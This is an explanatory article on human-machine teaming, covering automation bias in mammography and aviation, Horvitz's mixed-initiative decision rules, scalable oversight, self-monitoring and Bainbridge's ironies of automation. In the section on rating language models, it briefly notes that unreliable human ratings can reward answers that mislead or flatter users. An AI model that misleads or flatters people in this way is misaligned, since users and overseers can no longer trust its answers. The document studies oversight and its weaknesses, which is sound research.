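# Human-machine teaming and mixed-initiative oversight as a model of AI safety

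## What it means for a person and a machine to share control

In human-machine teaming, a person and an automated system carry out a task together, and each can affect the other's part. Pilots work this way with autopilots, drivers with lane-keeping systems, and doctors with programs that analyse medical images. In AI safety, the term also refers to the view that, to prevent harm, people and machines should each do what they do better, the machine should refer a question to a person when its answer is uncertain, and a person should be able to step in.

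Lawmakers have adopted part of this view. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems. Gaube, Langer and colleagues point out in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) that proposals for human oversight usually leave open what the overseer should do. Under their definition, the overseer's main tasks are to monitor the system's operation and output, and to intervene when professional judgement, fixed criteria or the law call for it.

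### A doctor and a program reading the same scans

Breast screening is a simple example. A radiologist looks at a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and decides whether to call the woman back for further tests. A program can analyse the same image and mark and score suspicious regions. A hospital can combine the two in several ways, three of which matter here.

Under approval, the program makes a suggestion on each scan and the doctor accepts or changes it. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* calls this a concurrent assistant and describes it as the screening option that involves the most interaction with the radiologist. It also saves the least work, because the doctor still looks at every scan.

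Under monitoring, the program does the routine reading, and the doctor watches the results and steps in when something looks wrong. Gaube and colleagues give a related example, a program that searches CT scans of the head for bleeding. A senior radiologist audits the diagnoses, while a clinical safety officer watches for drift, a change in the program's performance over time. Stepping in can mean correcting one patient's report immediately or retraining the program after weeks of poor results.

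The hospital can also divide the cases so that some scans get more human attention than others. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105,915 women to either AI-supported screening or the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read each scan. In the AI group, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the program sorted the scans into those for one radiologist and those for two, so a person still read every scan. A less cautious version would let the program clear the low-risk scans alone. Either way, radiologists may unconsciously change their threshold for calling a scan suspicious when the program gives them a pile with a higher share of likely cancers.

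### The terms, applied to the scans

The supervisor is the person responsible for judging, approving or correcting what the machine does. Under approval, the supervisor is the radiologist at the screen. Under monitoring, it may be someone who never used the program on that patient, such as a senior radiologist who audits the results.

In a mixed-initiative system, either the person or the machine may start an action, ask a question or hand over a step. For example, a radiologist may ask a program for its opinion, or the program may interrupt to warn her about a scan she has just marked as normal. A handoff passes control from the machine to the person or back, as when the program cannot process a blurred image and returns it to the radiologist. The scan can wait until she has studied it, but handoffs are harder in shared autonomy, where control of an activity such as driving passes between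 a person and a machine while the activity continues.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice, or to miss what it fails to report, despite other evidence that the machine is wrong. Researchers first described it in aviation, but both kinds of error also occur in mammography. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for grading such images. The first ten suggestions were all correct, so that readers would trust the program, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers graded 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The researchers had made up the suggestions, so, as the review *Augmentation or erosion?* cautions, the experiment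 measured how readers respond to advice they believe comes from AI. A deployed product might err less often, or on different scans.

The other half of the definition concerns cases where the machine gives no alert. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eyes of ten mammogram readers from Britain's NHS screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read the scans unaided, then with a commercial AI tool six weeks later. On cancers the tool had failed to mark, their median sensitivity, the share of cancers they caught, was 71% unaided and 39% with the tool, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. They also looked at those scans slightly less intently when using the tool. The test set included only 14 such cancers, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

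People can also trust a machine too little. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, discusses both automation bias and algorithm aversion, in which a radiologist rejects the machine's information. A good supervisor has to avoid both, which is easier if the machine gives some indication of how far to trust each answer.

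Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. If the program reports 80% confidence in each of its verdicts on 100 scans, about 80 of those verdicts should be right. A score from 0 to 100 may look like a probability without being one, and a hospital can check this only by comparing scores with outcomes.

Routing means deciding, case by case, whether to use the machine's answer or the person's. The simplest rule is to use the program's verdict when its confidence is above a set threshold and the doctor's otherwise. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, call this hybridisation and apply it to fact-checking; other machine-learning researchers call it learning to defer. Good calibration is not enough for good routing. A program that is right on 90% of scans could give every scan a confidence of 90%. It would be perfectly calibrated, but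 its scores would give no reason to send one scan rather than another to the doctor.

Complementarity is the result in which a person and a machine together perform better than the better of the two alone. Suppose that a doctor and a program separately read the same 100 scans, with these invented results:

| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Program right | 79 | 11 |
| Program wrong | 6 | 4 |

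The program alone gets 90 scans right and the doctor alone gets 85. If the two together get 88 right, the doctor has improved with the program's help, but the hospital would have done better to use the program by itself. The team achieves complementarity, meaning it does better than either would alone, only if it gets at least 91 right. A perfect router, which picks the correct answer whenever the program or the doctor has it, would get 96 right.

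*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) names the two cells in which the readers disagree. The opportunity is the share of cases in which the person would correct a machine error, here 6%. The risk is the share in which the person would replace a correct machine answer with a wrong one, here 11%. A perfect router can beat the better reader by at most the smaller of the two shares. If the doctor and the program made exactly the same mistakes, both shares would be zero and no routing rule could help. This ceiling applies to choosing between two finished answers. A doctor who studies the program's reasoning before answering might also solve some of the four scans that both got wrong, or might get wrong some of the six that only she would have got right.

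### How human ratings become part of a language model

People supervise language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, in a different way. Developers first train a model to predict the next piece of text in a huge body of writing. They then adjust it using human ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. In a common version, raters choose the better of two answers to the same request. A second model learns from many such choices to predict which answers raters will prefer. Developers then train the language model to give answers with higher predicted ratings.

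The raters are supervisors too, but their mistakes affect more people than a radiologist's. A radiologist who misses a tumour harms one patient, while raters who regularly prefer a fluent wrong answer to a plain right one push the model towards fluent wrong answers for all its users. Collecting more ratings evens out random slips but doesn't correct a mistake that most raters share. Shi and colleagues trace part of the problem to the limits of human thinking under time pressure, which lead to errors that training then builds into the system. Jain and colleagues warn that unreliable ratings can reward answers that only look good, including those that mislead or flatter the user. The danger grows as the answers become longer and harder to check.

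### A short chronology

The American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider proposed a partnership between people and computers in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), before most of the technology existed. He expected people to set goals and evaluate results while computers did the routine work, though he conceded that machines might one day outdo the brain at most tasks. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) pointed out that automation leaves people to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) described how software could weigh probabilities, benefits and drawbacks to decide whether to wait, ask the user or act. *Rise of Concerns about AI* (Dietterich and Horvitz, 2015) listed shared autonomy among five kinds of near-term risk from AI.

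Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, took a different approach to supervision. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) used the term scalable oversight for cases in which people can check a system's behaviour but cannot practically do so often, as with an office-cleaning robot that cannot ask about every object before throwing it away. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) still described this as a problem of sparse human feedback. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) focused instead on ability, defining scalable oversight as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the relevant skills. They also ran a small experiment in which people answered hard questions with the help of an unreliable chatbot.

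Since 2025, several experiments have combined this work with older research on people and computers. Jain and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, combined human and AI fact-checkers and argued that the two research communities needed each other. They prefer the term "amplified oversight" to "scalable oversight" because "scalable" can also mean checking a large number of outputs. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to 1,886 questions, ranging from specialist knowledge to detecting deception. Shi and colleagues then collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on tasks chosen for their relevance to AI safety.

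### Three positions and four questions

Supporters of shared control argue that people and machines have different strengths, so a well-designed combination should be safer and more accurate than either alone. They want machines to estimate their own uncertainty, refer doubtful cases to a person, and always let that person intervene.

The objection comes from human factors, the study of how people work with equipment. Its proponents argue that someone who watches an automated process instead of carrying it out loses awareness and readiness, and so may fail when needed. They call this loss the out-of-the-loop problem.

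Researchers on scalable oversight study cases where even an alert supervisor could not reliably judge the machine's work unaided. They look for ways to use AI to strengthen the supervisor's judgement, such as debate, in which two AI systems argue opposing sides before a judge less capable than they are.

Four questions divide these positions, and each is open to experiment:

- Do a person and a machine together beat the better of the two? The case for shared control as a source of accuracy depends on it, and the answer may change as machines improve.
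- Can people take back control in time? This matters most in cars and aircraft, where the situation keeps changing while the person works out what is happening.
- Does AI help let people catch AI errors? The same help that informs a supervisor can also pass on the machine's mistakes.
- Can people trust the machine's reports about its own work? Routing relies on its stated confidence, and a supervisor who cannot check an answer directly may have little else to go on.

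## The case for machines that share control and know when to ask

Eric Horvitz, a computer scientist at Microsoft, made the idea of shared control precise in his 1999 paper on mixed-initiative interfaces. At the time, some researchers wanted automated agents that would guess what users needed and do it for them. Others, including Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland, preferred direct manipulation, in which users carry out each step themselves with menus, buttons and icons. Horvitz argued that a program could combine the two approaches, and built one to demonstrate this.

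### An email assistant that guesses

The program, LookOut, worked inside Microsoft's Outlook email and calendar software. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that she would want to schedule a meeting or look at her calendar. It used a text classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort texts into categories. LookOut first learned from about 500 messages that called for the calendar and 500 that did not, then kept learning from each user. If she opened her calendar soon after reading a message, LookOut saved that message as another example of one that called for the calendar.

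When the probability was high enough, LookOut searched the message for a date and time, worked out which day the sender meant by "tomorrow", and filled in an appointment for the user to correct or save. If it found no exact time, it opened the calendar at the most likely day, week or month and left the rest to the user. Horvitz drew from this the general principle that a program should do less when it is uncertain, but do it correctly.

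At lower probabilities, LookOut asked the user whether she wanted help. In one mode, an animated character asked aloud and understood replies such as "sure" and "go away". If she was too busy to answer, the character made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. At the lowest probabilities, LookOut did nothing, though she could still start it by clicking an icon. Horvitz also studied when to interrupt and found that users spent longer on long messages before turning to their calendars, so LookOut waited longer before offering help with them.

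### When to act

LookOut's choice between acting and waiting follows a rule from decision theory. Let G mean that the user wants a meeting scheduled, and A that the program acts; the sign ¬ means "not". There are four possible outcomes, and each has a utility, a number from 0 to 1 for how good it is for the user. The numbers here are invented:

| | User wants a meeting (G) | User does not (¬G) |
|---|---|---|
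| Program acts (A) | u(A,G) = 1 | u(A,¬G) = 0.1 |
| Program does nothing (¬A) | u(¬A,G) = 0.4 | u(¬A,¬G) = 1 |

Write p for the probability that she wants a meeting, given the text of the message. The expected utility of each choice is the average of its two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

Acting: p × u(A,G) + (1 − p) × u(A,¬G)

Doing nothing: p × u(¬A,G) + (1 − p) × u(¬A,¬G)

The program should act when the value of acting is higher. The two values are equal at a threshold, p*, where

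p* × [u(A,G) − u(¬A,G)] = (1 − p*) × [u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G)]

The bracket on the left is what the user gains from help she wants. The bracket on the right is what she loses from help she doesn't want. Solving for p* gives

p* = [u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G)] / ([u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G)] + [u(A,G) − u(¬A,G)])

So the threshold, p*, is the loss from unwanted help divided by the sum of that loss and the gain from wanted help. In the example, the loss is 0.9 and the gain is 0.6, so p* is 0.9/1.5, or 0.6. The program should act if the probability that the user wants help is above 60%.

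The threshold depends on the circumstances. An unwanted window is more annoying to someone concentrating on other work, which lowers u(A,¬G) and raises the threshold. A user in a hurry loses more if she has to make the appointment herself, which lowers u(¬A,G) and the threshold. If u(¬A,G) falls from 0.4 to 0.1, the threshold falls from 0.6 to 0.5.

### When to ask

Asking adds two more utilities, u(D,G) and u(D,¬G), where D stands for dialogue. If the user wants a meeting, a question is usually a little worse than simply getting the appointment, because she has to answer it. If she doesn't, a question is usually much better than an unwanted appointment, because she only has to say no. Suppose that u(D,G) is 0.85 and u(D,¬G) is 0.8. The expected utilities of the three options are then:

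- doing nothing: 1 − 0.6p
- asking: 0.8 + 0.05p
- acting: 0.1 + 0.9p

The program should do nothing when p is below about 0.31 (0.2/0.65), act when p is above about 0.82 (0.7/0.85), and ask in between. At p = 0.7, a program that could not ask would act, with an expected utility of 0.73. Asking raises this to 0.835.

Questions also take up the user's attention. If she is busy and both asking utilities fall by 0.15, the range in which the program should ask shrinks to between about 0.54 and 0.65. If they fall by more than 0.19, it should never ask, however uncertain it is. In Horvitz's version, the machine decides whether to ask by weighing its uncertainty against how disruptive the question would be. LookOut came with default utilities, but users could change them or set the two thresholds directly.

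### What the rule takes for granted

LookOut's uncertainty is about what the user wants, which she knows, so the system can resolve it by asking her. She can also see at a glance whether the appointment is right and correct it in a few seconds if it isn't.

A radiologist reading a difficult scan may not know whether it shows cancer, so a program that asks her may get a wrong answer. If the program wrongly marks the scan as normal, nobody may notice for months. The same mathematics applies, but the utilities change. A question is less useful when the answer may be wrong, and a mistaken action does more harm when no one corrects it. The rule also needs an accurate probability p, since a program that is right only 60% of the time when it is 90% confident will act in cases where it should have asked.

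### Asking a crowd about galaxies

Horvitz later studied machines that ask people about facts. *Combining Human and Machine Intelligence in Large-scale Crowdsourcing* (Kamar, Hacker and Horvitz, 2012) used data from Galaxy Zoo, where volunteers sort images from a sky survey into six classes, such as elliptical galaxies and clockwise spirals. Each galaxy in the data had between 30 and 95 votes, 44 on average, and the researchers wanted to know how many were necessary.

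Their system, CrowdSynth, decided after each vote whether to ask for another. One model predicted the final classification from the votes so far and from 453 features that image-analysis software had already extracted. Another predicted how the next volunteer would vote. CrowdSynth used both models to estimate the value of information, which is the expected improvement in the final answer from collecting more votes, minus the cost of collecting them.

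This is harder to calculate than LookOut's thresholds, because a single vote has very little effect on the prediction. For some galaxies, even ten identical votes would not have changed it. A program that looked only a few votes ahead would wrongly calculate that asking for more was pointless. The researchers therefore had CrowdSynth simulate 2,000 possible sequences of future votes before each decision and compare stopping now with stopping later.

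They tested it by replaying 44,350 recorded votes on 1,000 galaxies. The best version reached 95% accuracy with 23% of the votes, and with 47% it was as accurate as a system that used them all. But when votes were expensive compared with the reward for a correct answer, none of the methods did better than asking nobody. Similarly, the range for asking disappears in the LookOut example when questions are too burdensome.

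The experiment shows how much human effort a machine can save, but it could not show a machine improving on the whole crowd, because the crowd's votes defined the correct answer. A classification counted as correct if at least 80% of the volunteers chose it once all the votes were in, and galaxies without such a majority counted as undecidable. Kamar and colleagues note that experts agreed with the crowd in more than 90% of cases, so the crowd is a good standard for galaxies, but many safety problems have no such crowd.

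### Training a model for the team

Engineers usually train a model to be as accurate as possible by itself, and only then work out when it should consult a person. In *Learning to Complement Humans*, Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020) trained the model and its policy for consulting a person together. They reasoned that a model with limited capacity can't learn everything, so it should concentrate on the cases that people find difficult and leave the rest to them.

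In the simpler of their two methods, a number q between 0 and 1 represents how far the system relies on the person for a given case. If h is the person's answer and m is the model's, the system's answer during training is a blend:

q × h + (1 − q) × m

Training reduces the sum of this blend's error and a penalty of c × q for the person's time. When q is close to 1, the model's answer hardly affects the blend, so its mistakes on that case add almost nothing to the error. Training therefore improves the model mainly on the cases it will have to handle alone. After training, the system makes a yes-or-no decision about consulting the person on each new case. The other method uses a value-of-information calculation and trains the models for it jointly as well.

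The researchers compared joint training with the usual approach on two tasks. One was Galaxy Zoo again, this time with a single volunteer's vote as the human answer. The other was finding breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes, using 127 slides that a panel of pathologists had read under realistic time pressure. A pathologist with unlimited time had provided the correct answers. These are the results for the value-of-information method, where loss combines errors with the cost of consulting people:

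| Task | Model | Average reduction in loss from joint training |
|---|---|---|
| Galaxies | One layer | 38.9% |
| Galaxies | Two layers, 50 units | 9.0% |
| Galaxies | Two layers, 100 units | 8.9% |
| Cancer slides | One layer | 4.5% |
| Cancer slides | Two layers, 20 units | 1.8% |
| Cancer slides | Two layers, 50 units | 0.03% |

The benefit was largest for the smallest neural networks, those with the fewest layers and units. A larger network makes fewer mistakes, so there is less to gain from choosing which mistakes it makes. The benefit also grew when the researchers counted a missed cancer as twice as bad as a false alarm. With two-layer models, joint training then reduced the loss by up to 10% in the simpler method, where it had made no difference before.

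The cancer slides also show how joint training works. More than 68% of the pathologists' errors fell within a group of only 10% of the slides. The conventionally trained model got 29% of that group wrong, and the jointly trained one got none wrong. In exchange, it made more errors on slides that the pathologists almost always read correctly. The overall loss fell by just 2%. The group contains only about 13 slides, so the jointly trained model's perfect score on it may be partly luck.

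A model trained this way can perform worse on its own. On one class of galaxies, the jointly trained model made more errors than the conventional one when working alone, but did better when it could consult a volunteer. A hospital that bought such a model and then cut back on pathologists could end up with worse diagnoses than with an ordinary model.

Wilder and colleagues used recorded answers from people who had not seen the machine's answers, so automation bias could not affect the results. It might in a clinic where the doctor sees the program's answer first, so tests with live teams are needed to show whether the gains persist. *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues, 2023) extended the approach from classification to choosing actions. The system it describes also covers teams of several people with different abilities, and future cases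 that differ from the training data.

### Five risks and a request for directions

A misplaced appointment or a misclassified galaxy does little harm. In their 2015 column, Dietterich and Horvitz applied similar ideas to systems that make high-stakes decisions. Several prominent people had recently warned that AI might threaten humanity's survival. Thomas Dietterich, of Oregon State University, was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, and Horvitz was a former president. They urged their colleagues to concentrate on five nearer risks:

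- Bugs: errors in AI software, including bad behaviour in situations the designers did not foresee.
- Cyberattacks: for example, an attacker could alter a system's training data to change its behaviour.
- The "Sorcerer's Apprentice": a system follows an instruction literally, as when a self-driving car told to reach the airport as fast as possible drives at 125 mph.
- Shared autonomy: control has to pass quickly between a person and a machine.
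- Socioeconomic effects: automation changes who has work and how wealth is distributed.

Their answer to the Sorcerer's Apprentice problem resembles the design of LookOut. An AI system should work out what people intend, check whether most people would find the requested behaviour reasonable, know when to stop and "ask for directions", and accept feedback at any time. But a wrong guess can be harder to correct than it is in LookOut, where the user can delete an appointment. The passenger in a speeding car may have no time to correct the instruction.

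Dietterich and Horvitz were enthusiastic about combining people and machines. One of their examples was Foldit, an online game whose players worked out the structure of a viral protein in three weeks, which they said neither people nor computers could have done alone. But they also counted shared autonomy as a separate danger. A person who takes over without having paid very close attention will not understand the situation in detail and may make poor decisions. They said this had happened to pilots taking over from autopilots, and cited China Airlines Flight 006. They proposed that AI systems should predict when a person will have to take control and supply the information that person will need. This would help more with foreseeable handoffs, such as a motorway exit, than with failures the machine cannot predict.

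For unforeseen situations they suggested self-monitoring, in which a separate process would check the system's actions against the designers' core intentions and step in or raise an alarm when the two diverged. Researchers were already using similar methods to check ordinary software as it ran. But a monitor is only as good as its description of what the designers intended. Designers who forgot to program a car not to speed may have left that rule out of the monitor as well.

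### What the two authors said about superintelligence

Dietterich and Horvitz wrote that computer scientists must keep investigating how people might lose control of machine intelligence, "even if we judge the risks to be very small" and far off. They doubted the popular scenario of an "intelligence explosion," in which an AI system designs ever more intelligent versions of itself. They thought it conflicted with what was known about the limits that computational complexity places on learning and reasoning. But they accepted that self-design might produce large jumps in ability. They also pointed out that a system in charge of weapons or financial markets could be dangerous without being especially intelligent. If further study found a significant risk, they wanted researchers to develop safety practices for it.

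Horvitz was more confident when he spoke for himself. In a video after receiving a prize for his AI research, he mentioned the fear that people might lose control of certain kinds of intelligence and said, "I fundamentally don't think that's going to happen." ITPro's *Microsoft research chief hits back at AI doom & gloom* presented his remarks as contradicting the "doomsday scenarios" that Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk had recently described.

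Microsoft's *Reflections on AI and the future of human flourishing* (2023) is Horvitz's introduction to a collection of essays by 20 experts who had early access to OpenAI's GPT-4. He wrote that the model left him "awestruck" and that he saw in it glimmers of intelligence beyond those of earlier systems. He still hoped for AI that would complement human intellect and creativity, and he called for technical work and policies to prevent misuse and unintended harm.

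Horvitz also signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that ranks the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The organisation's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) dates the release to 30 May 2023, the same day as his essay. The statement gives no probability or date, so a person could sign it and still think the risk is small. Even so, it is very different from telling people that loss of control isn't going to happen.

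In February 2026 he told an audience at Stanford that the companies making AI models would eventually "become like electric power companies". The Stanford Daily, in *Microsoft CSO calls for AI governance, foresees changes to human existence* (2026), took this to mean that the companies can't guarantee safety in every use of their products. He advised hospitals to test medical models on their own patients, since a model trained at one hospital often fails at another. That June, Udinmwen's *Researchers warn advanced AI agents are quietly creating a knowledge gap* (2026) reported his warning that people are struggling to keep up with AI and have a "narrowing window" in which to understand it. That matters for his 1999 rule, which works best when the person can tell whether the machine has done the right thing.

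### Organisations that can cope with mistakes

A doctor or driver rarely deals with a machine entirely alone. In *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018), Dietterich argued that in high-risk work, safety depends on the whole organisation that uses the AI system. He drew on studies of nuclear power plants, aircraft carriers and electricity grids. The sociologist Charles Perrow had argued after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident that catastrophes are unavoidable in sufficiently complex systems. Other researchers responded by studying organisations that run dangerous technology and manage to avoid accidents. They found five shared habits:

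- Staff look for new ways in which things could fail, study near misses, and treat a long run without failures as a sign that they aren't looking hard enough.
- They seek several explanations for an event, and hire people with different backgrounds to provide them.
- A small group always keeps a detailed picture of what the system is doing.
- Teams practise improvising, so that they can handle surprises.
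- Anyone can raise an alarm and stop operations, and news of a problem spreads widely instead of following a fixed chain of command.

Dietterich wanted AI systems to support the same habits. They should watch for anomalies in their own behaviour, the human team's behaviour and their surroundings. They should combine several different models, so that an error in one is less likely to be disastrous. People should be able to understand and predict what the systems do. The systems should also keep track of what they and each person on the team are good at, and send problems to the right person. This goes further than LookOut, which had only one user to ask.

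Dietterich also argued that no one should deploy AI where the organisation around it can't be made reliable. His example was face recognition, which police in South Wales used at 15 public events. They caught 234 people wanted on warrants, but the system also raised 2,451 false alarms, so about 91% of its alarms were wrong. Dietterich thought a police force could manage this with careful procedures, such as having a person check every alarm. He objected to putting the same technology in body cameras, because an officer facing someone who may be armed has no time for such checks. The two cases differ in whether the person with the power to step in has the time and information to use it.

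Dietterich's last proposal is that AI systems should watch the human team for overconfidence, complacency and loss of attention, and be able to halt operations when they detect them. Any crew member on a well-run ship can already stop work on the same principle. But the machine could stop the team by mistake, and in some settings, such as surgery, stopping may also be dangerous. Dietterich wrote that improving technology should make such a system possible, but he did not test one.

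### High automation and high control

Many engineers have assumed that more automation must mean less human control. A scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978 has ten levels, running from full human control to full automation, and the Society of Automotive Engineers' six levels for self-driving cars follow the same pattern. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, who had argued for direct manipulation in the 1990s, rejects the assumption. He measures control and automation separately, which gives four combinations:

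| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| High human control | Playing the piano, riding a bicycle | Surgical robots that let a surgeon make finer cuts |
| Low human control | Clocks, mousetraps, land mines | Airbags, pacemakers, anti-lock brakes |

Shneiderman thinks designers should usually aim for both high human control and high automation, especially in complex tasks that nobody fully understands. A surgical robot automates much of the fine movement, but the surgeon decides where to cut and can cut more precisely than by hand. Simpler and more predictable tasks need less human control. An airbag has to open too quickly for a person to control it, so such devices need extremely careful design, extensive testing and monitoring in use.

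Both automation and human control can be excessive. Shneiderman's example of excessive automation is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose automatic system depended on one sensor. Its designers believed the system could not fail, so they left it out of the manual, and pilots received no training in how to override it. Too much human control is also dangerous, because people make deadly mistakes. He approves of interlocks that block certain actions, such as the one that prevents pilots from engaging reverse thrust until a sensor shows that the aircraft is on the ground.

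He also objects to describing computers as teammates or partners. He thinks this language distracts designers from what computers do differently from people and blurs who is responsible when something goes wrong. Horvitz's LookOut, with its courteous animated assistant, is the kind of design he has in mind, though it also left the user in charge of the final result. Despite their different vocabulary, both men want powerful automation that a person can direct and correct.

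Shneiderman's four combinations are a way of thinking about design, and he supports them with examples instead of experiments. The examples show that some machines combine high automation with high control. But a surgeon guiding a robot makes decisions throughout the operation, while the driver of a largely self-driving car may have nothing to do for an hour. Shneiderman criticises Tesla for the name "Autopilot", which suggests more than the system can do, and for letting drivers ignore warnings to watch the road. In the longer term, he imagines regional centres supervising thousands of cars, as air traffic controllers supervise aircraft, so that drivers need to control their cars less.

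## The objection that people make poor supervisors of automation

Someone who only watches a machine gets very little practice at the work, unlike a surgeon who guides a robot, yet has to take over when the machine fails. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described this problem in 1983, mainly from studies of chemical plants and similar industries. She also criticised the idea behind much of the case for shared control, that people and machines should each get the tasks they do better. She thought it neglected how giving tasks to the machine affects people's skills and motivation.

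### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge began with the designer who thinks operators are unreliable. Such a designer automates as much of their work as possible, but leaves them the tasks the designer couldn't work out how to automate. The machine does the easy work, and the operator has to watch it and take over when something goes wrong.

Taking over from automation requires physical skill. An experienced operator can bring a plant to a new output level smoothly, with a few actions. An inexperienced one overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. Skills fade without use, so an expert operator who has spent a long time monitoring may control the plant like a beginner. He may not know whether a strange reading comes from a fault or from his own clumsy correction. He also needs more skill than usual, because the plant is probably already behaving abnormally when he takes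 over.

The operator also needs to understand the plant. People remember best what they use often, and operators learn how a process behaves by controlling it and seeing the results. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on skills that operators had learned under manual control, and that the next generation would not have those skills. Even an expert needs to know what the process is currently doing. Operators of manual plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to find out, but in an emergency there may be no time for this.

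Monitoring is also hard, as experiments have found that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. An alarm can alert operators to a problem, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Some plants made operators log the readings to keep them attentive, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

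Bainbridge's most serious objection was that companies install a computer because it does the job better than the operator, then give the operator the "impossible task" of checking it. If the computer makes decisions faster and takes more factors into account, the operator can't check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. If the company chose the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is also unclear whose judgement to follow when the operator and the computer disagree.

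She suggested that operators could control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen, so she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice at work.

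In some cases she would remove the supervisor's role altogether. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the plant should do it automatically. If a failure develops within seconds, only an automatic response is fast enough. If engineers cannot make that response reliable, and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant. Human skill is still needed in systems that can't just shut down, such as an aircraft in flight.

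Three decades after Bainbridge's paper, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed three fields and found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained. Bainbridge based her argument on other people's research, and later experiments tested parts of it more directly.

### Following a machine that is wrong

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published one of the best-known experiments on automation bias in 1999. Skitka also described an experiment of the same design in her report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?* Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They followed a moving target with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map. When a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point, they had to press the correct button.

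Half of the students also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to press. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events, and on another six it gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted. The experimenters had told the students that the aid could make mistakes but the gauges and map were always accurate.

Students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Students with the aid also followed 65% of its false instructions. Only one of them followed none, and 23% followed all six. These are the average numbers of correct responses, with the second row calculated from the other two:

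| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 12 on which it was silent or wrong | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The students with the aid did better overall than those without it. They did worse on the events the aid got wrong, which Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) took as a warning about modern cockpits. Their overall score was almost the same as the 88 the aid would have achieved alone, so their supervision added very little. If they had kept the aid's benefit on the 88 events it got right and matched the other group on the 12 it got wrong, they would have scored about 95. That target is optimistic, because the students without the aid had no false instructions to resist.

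The students underestimated the aid. On average, they thought it announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%. Those who felt it had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds.

The participants were students earning course credit, and no lives were at stake. The aid failed 12 times in just over an hour, far more often than a safety-critical system should. Professionals have more reason to check an aid's output, but rarer failures may make checking seem less necessary.

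The results don't show why students followed false instructions. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes weak automation bias, in which people fail to consult evidence they could easily check, from strong automation bias, in which they know that the evidence contradicts the machine and follow it anyway. A student who pressed the button when the gauge was normal might have shown either kind. Making people look at the gauge would help only with weak bias.

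### Whether training or expertise removes the bias

In a second experiment, Skitka tested several remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. One group learned that they could check the aid's instructions, and a second learned that they had to. A third group also learned about automation bias and how to avoid it. Out of six false instructions, the three groups followed an average of 3.84, 3.31 and 2.59, respectively. Only the third group did significantly better than the others. The training did not reduce the number of unannounced events that students missed. Adding a second person, or displaying the word "Verify" with each instruction, did not reduce either kind of error.

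Mosier, Skitka and Heers studied professional pilots in simulated flights. Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to check the automation and made fewer errors, though they may have been more careful to begin with. Some pilots remembered seeing expected warning signs that had not been there.

*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), a research review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, concluded that automation bias affects both novices and experts, and that training and instructions cannot prevent it. If "prevent" means "eliminate", this is consistent with Skitka's results, in which teaching students about the bias cut the number of false instructions they followed by about a third. Experience also helped the radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study, but even the very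 experienced ones graded fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggested grade was wrong.

Parasuraman and Manzey linked complacency to divided attention. It appears when other tasks compete with watching the automation, as the joystick task did for Skitka's students. A hospital or airline could therefore reduce the risk by giving supervisors fewer other duties, though this would reduce the savings from automation.

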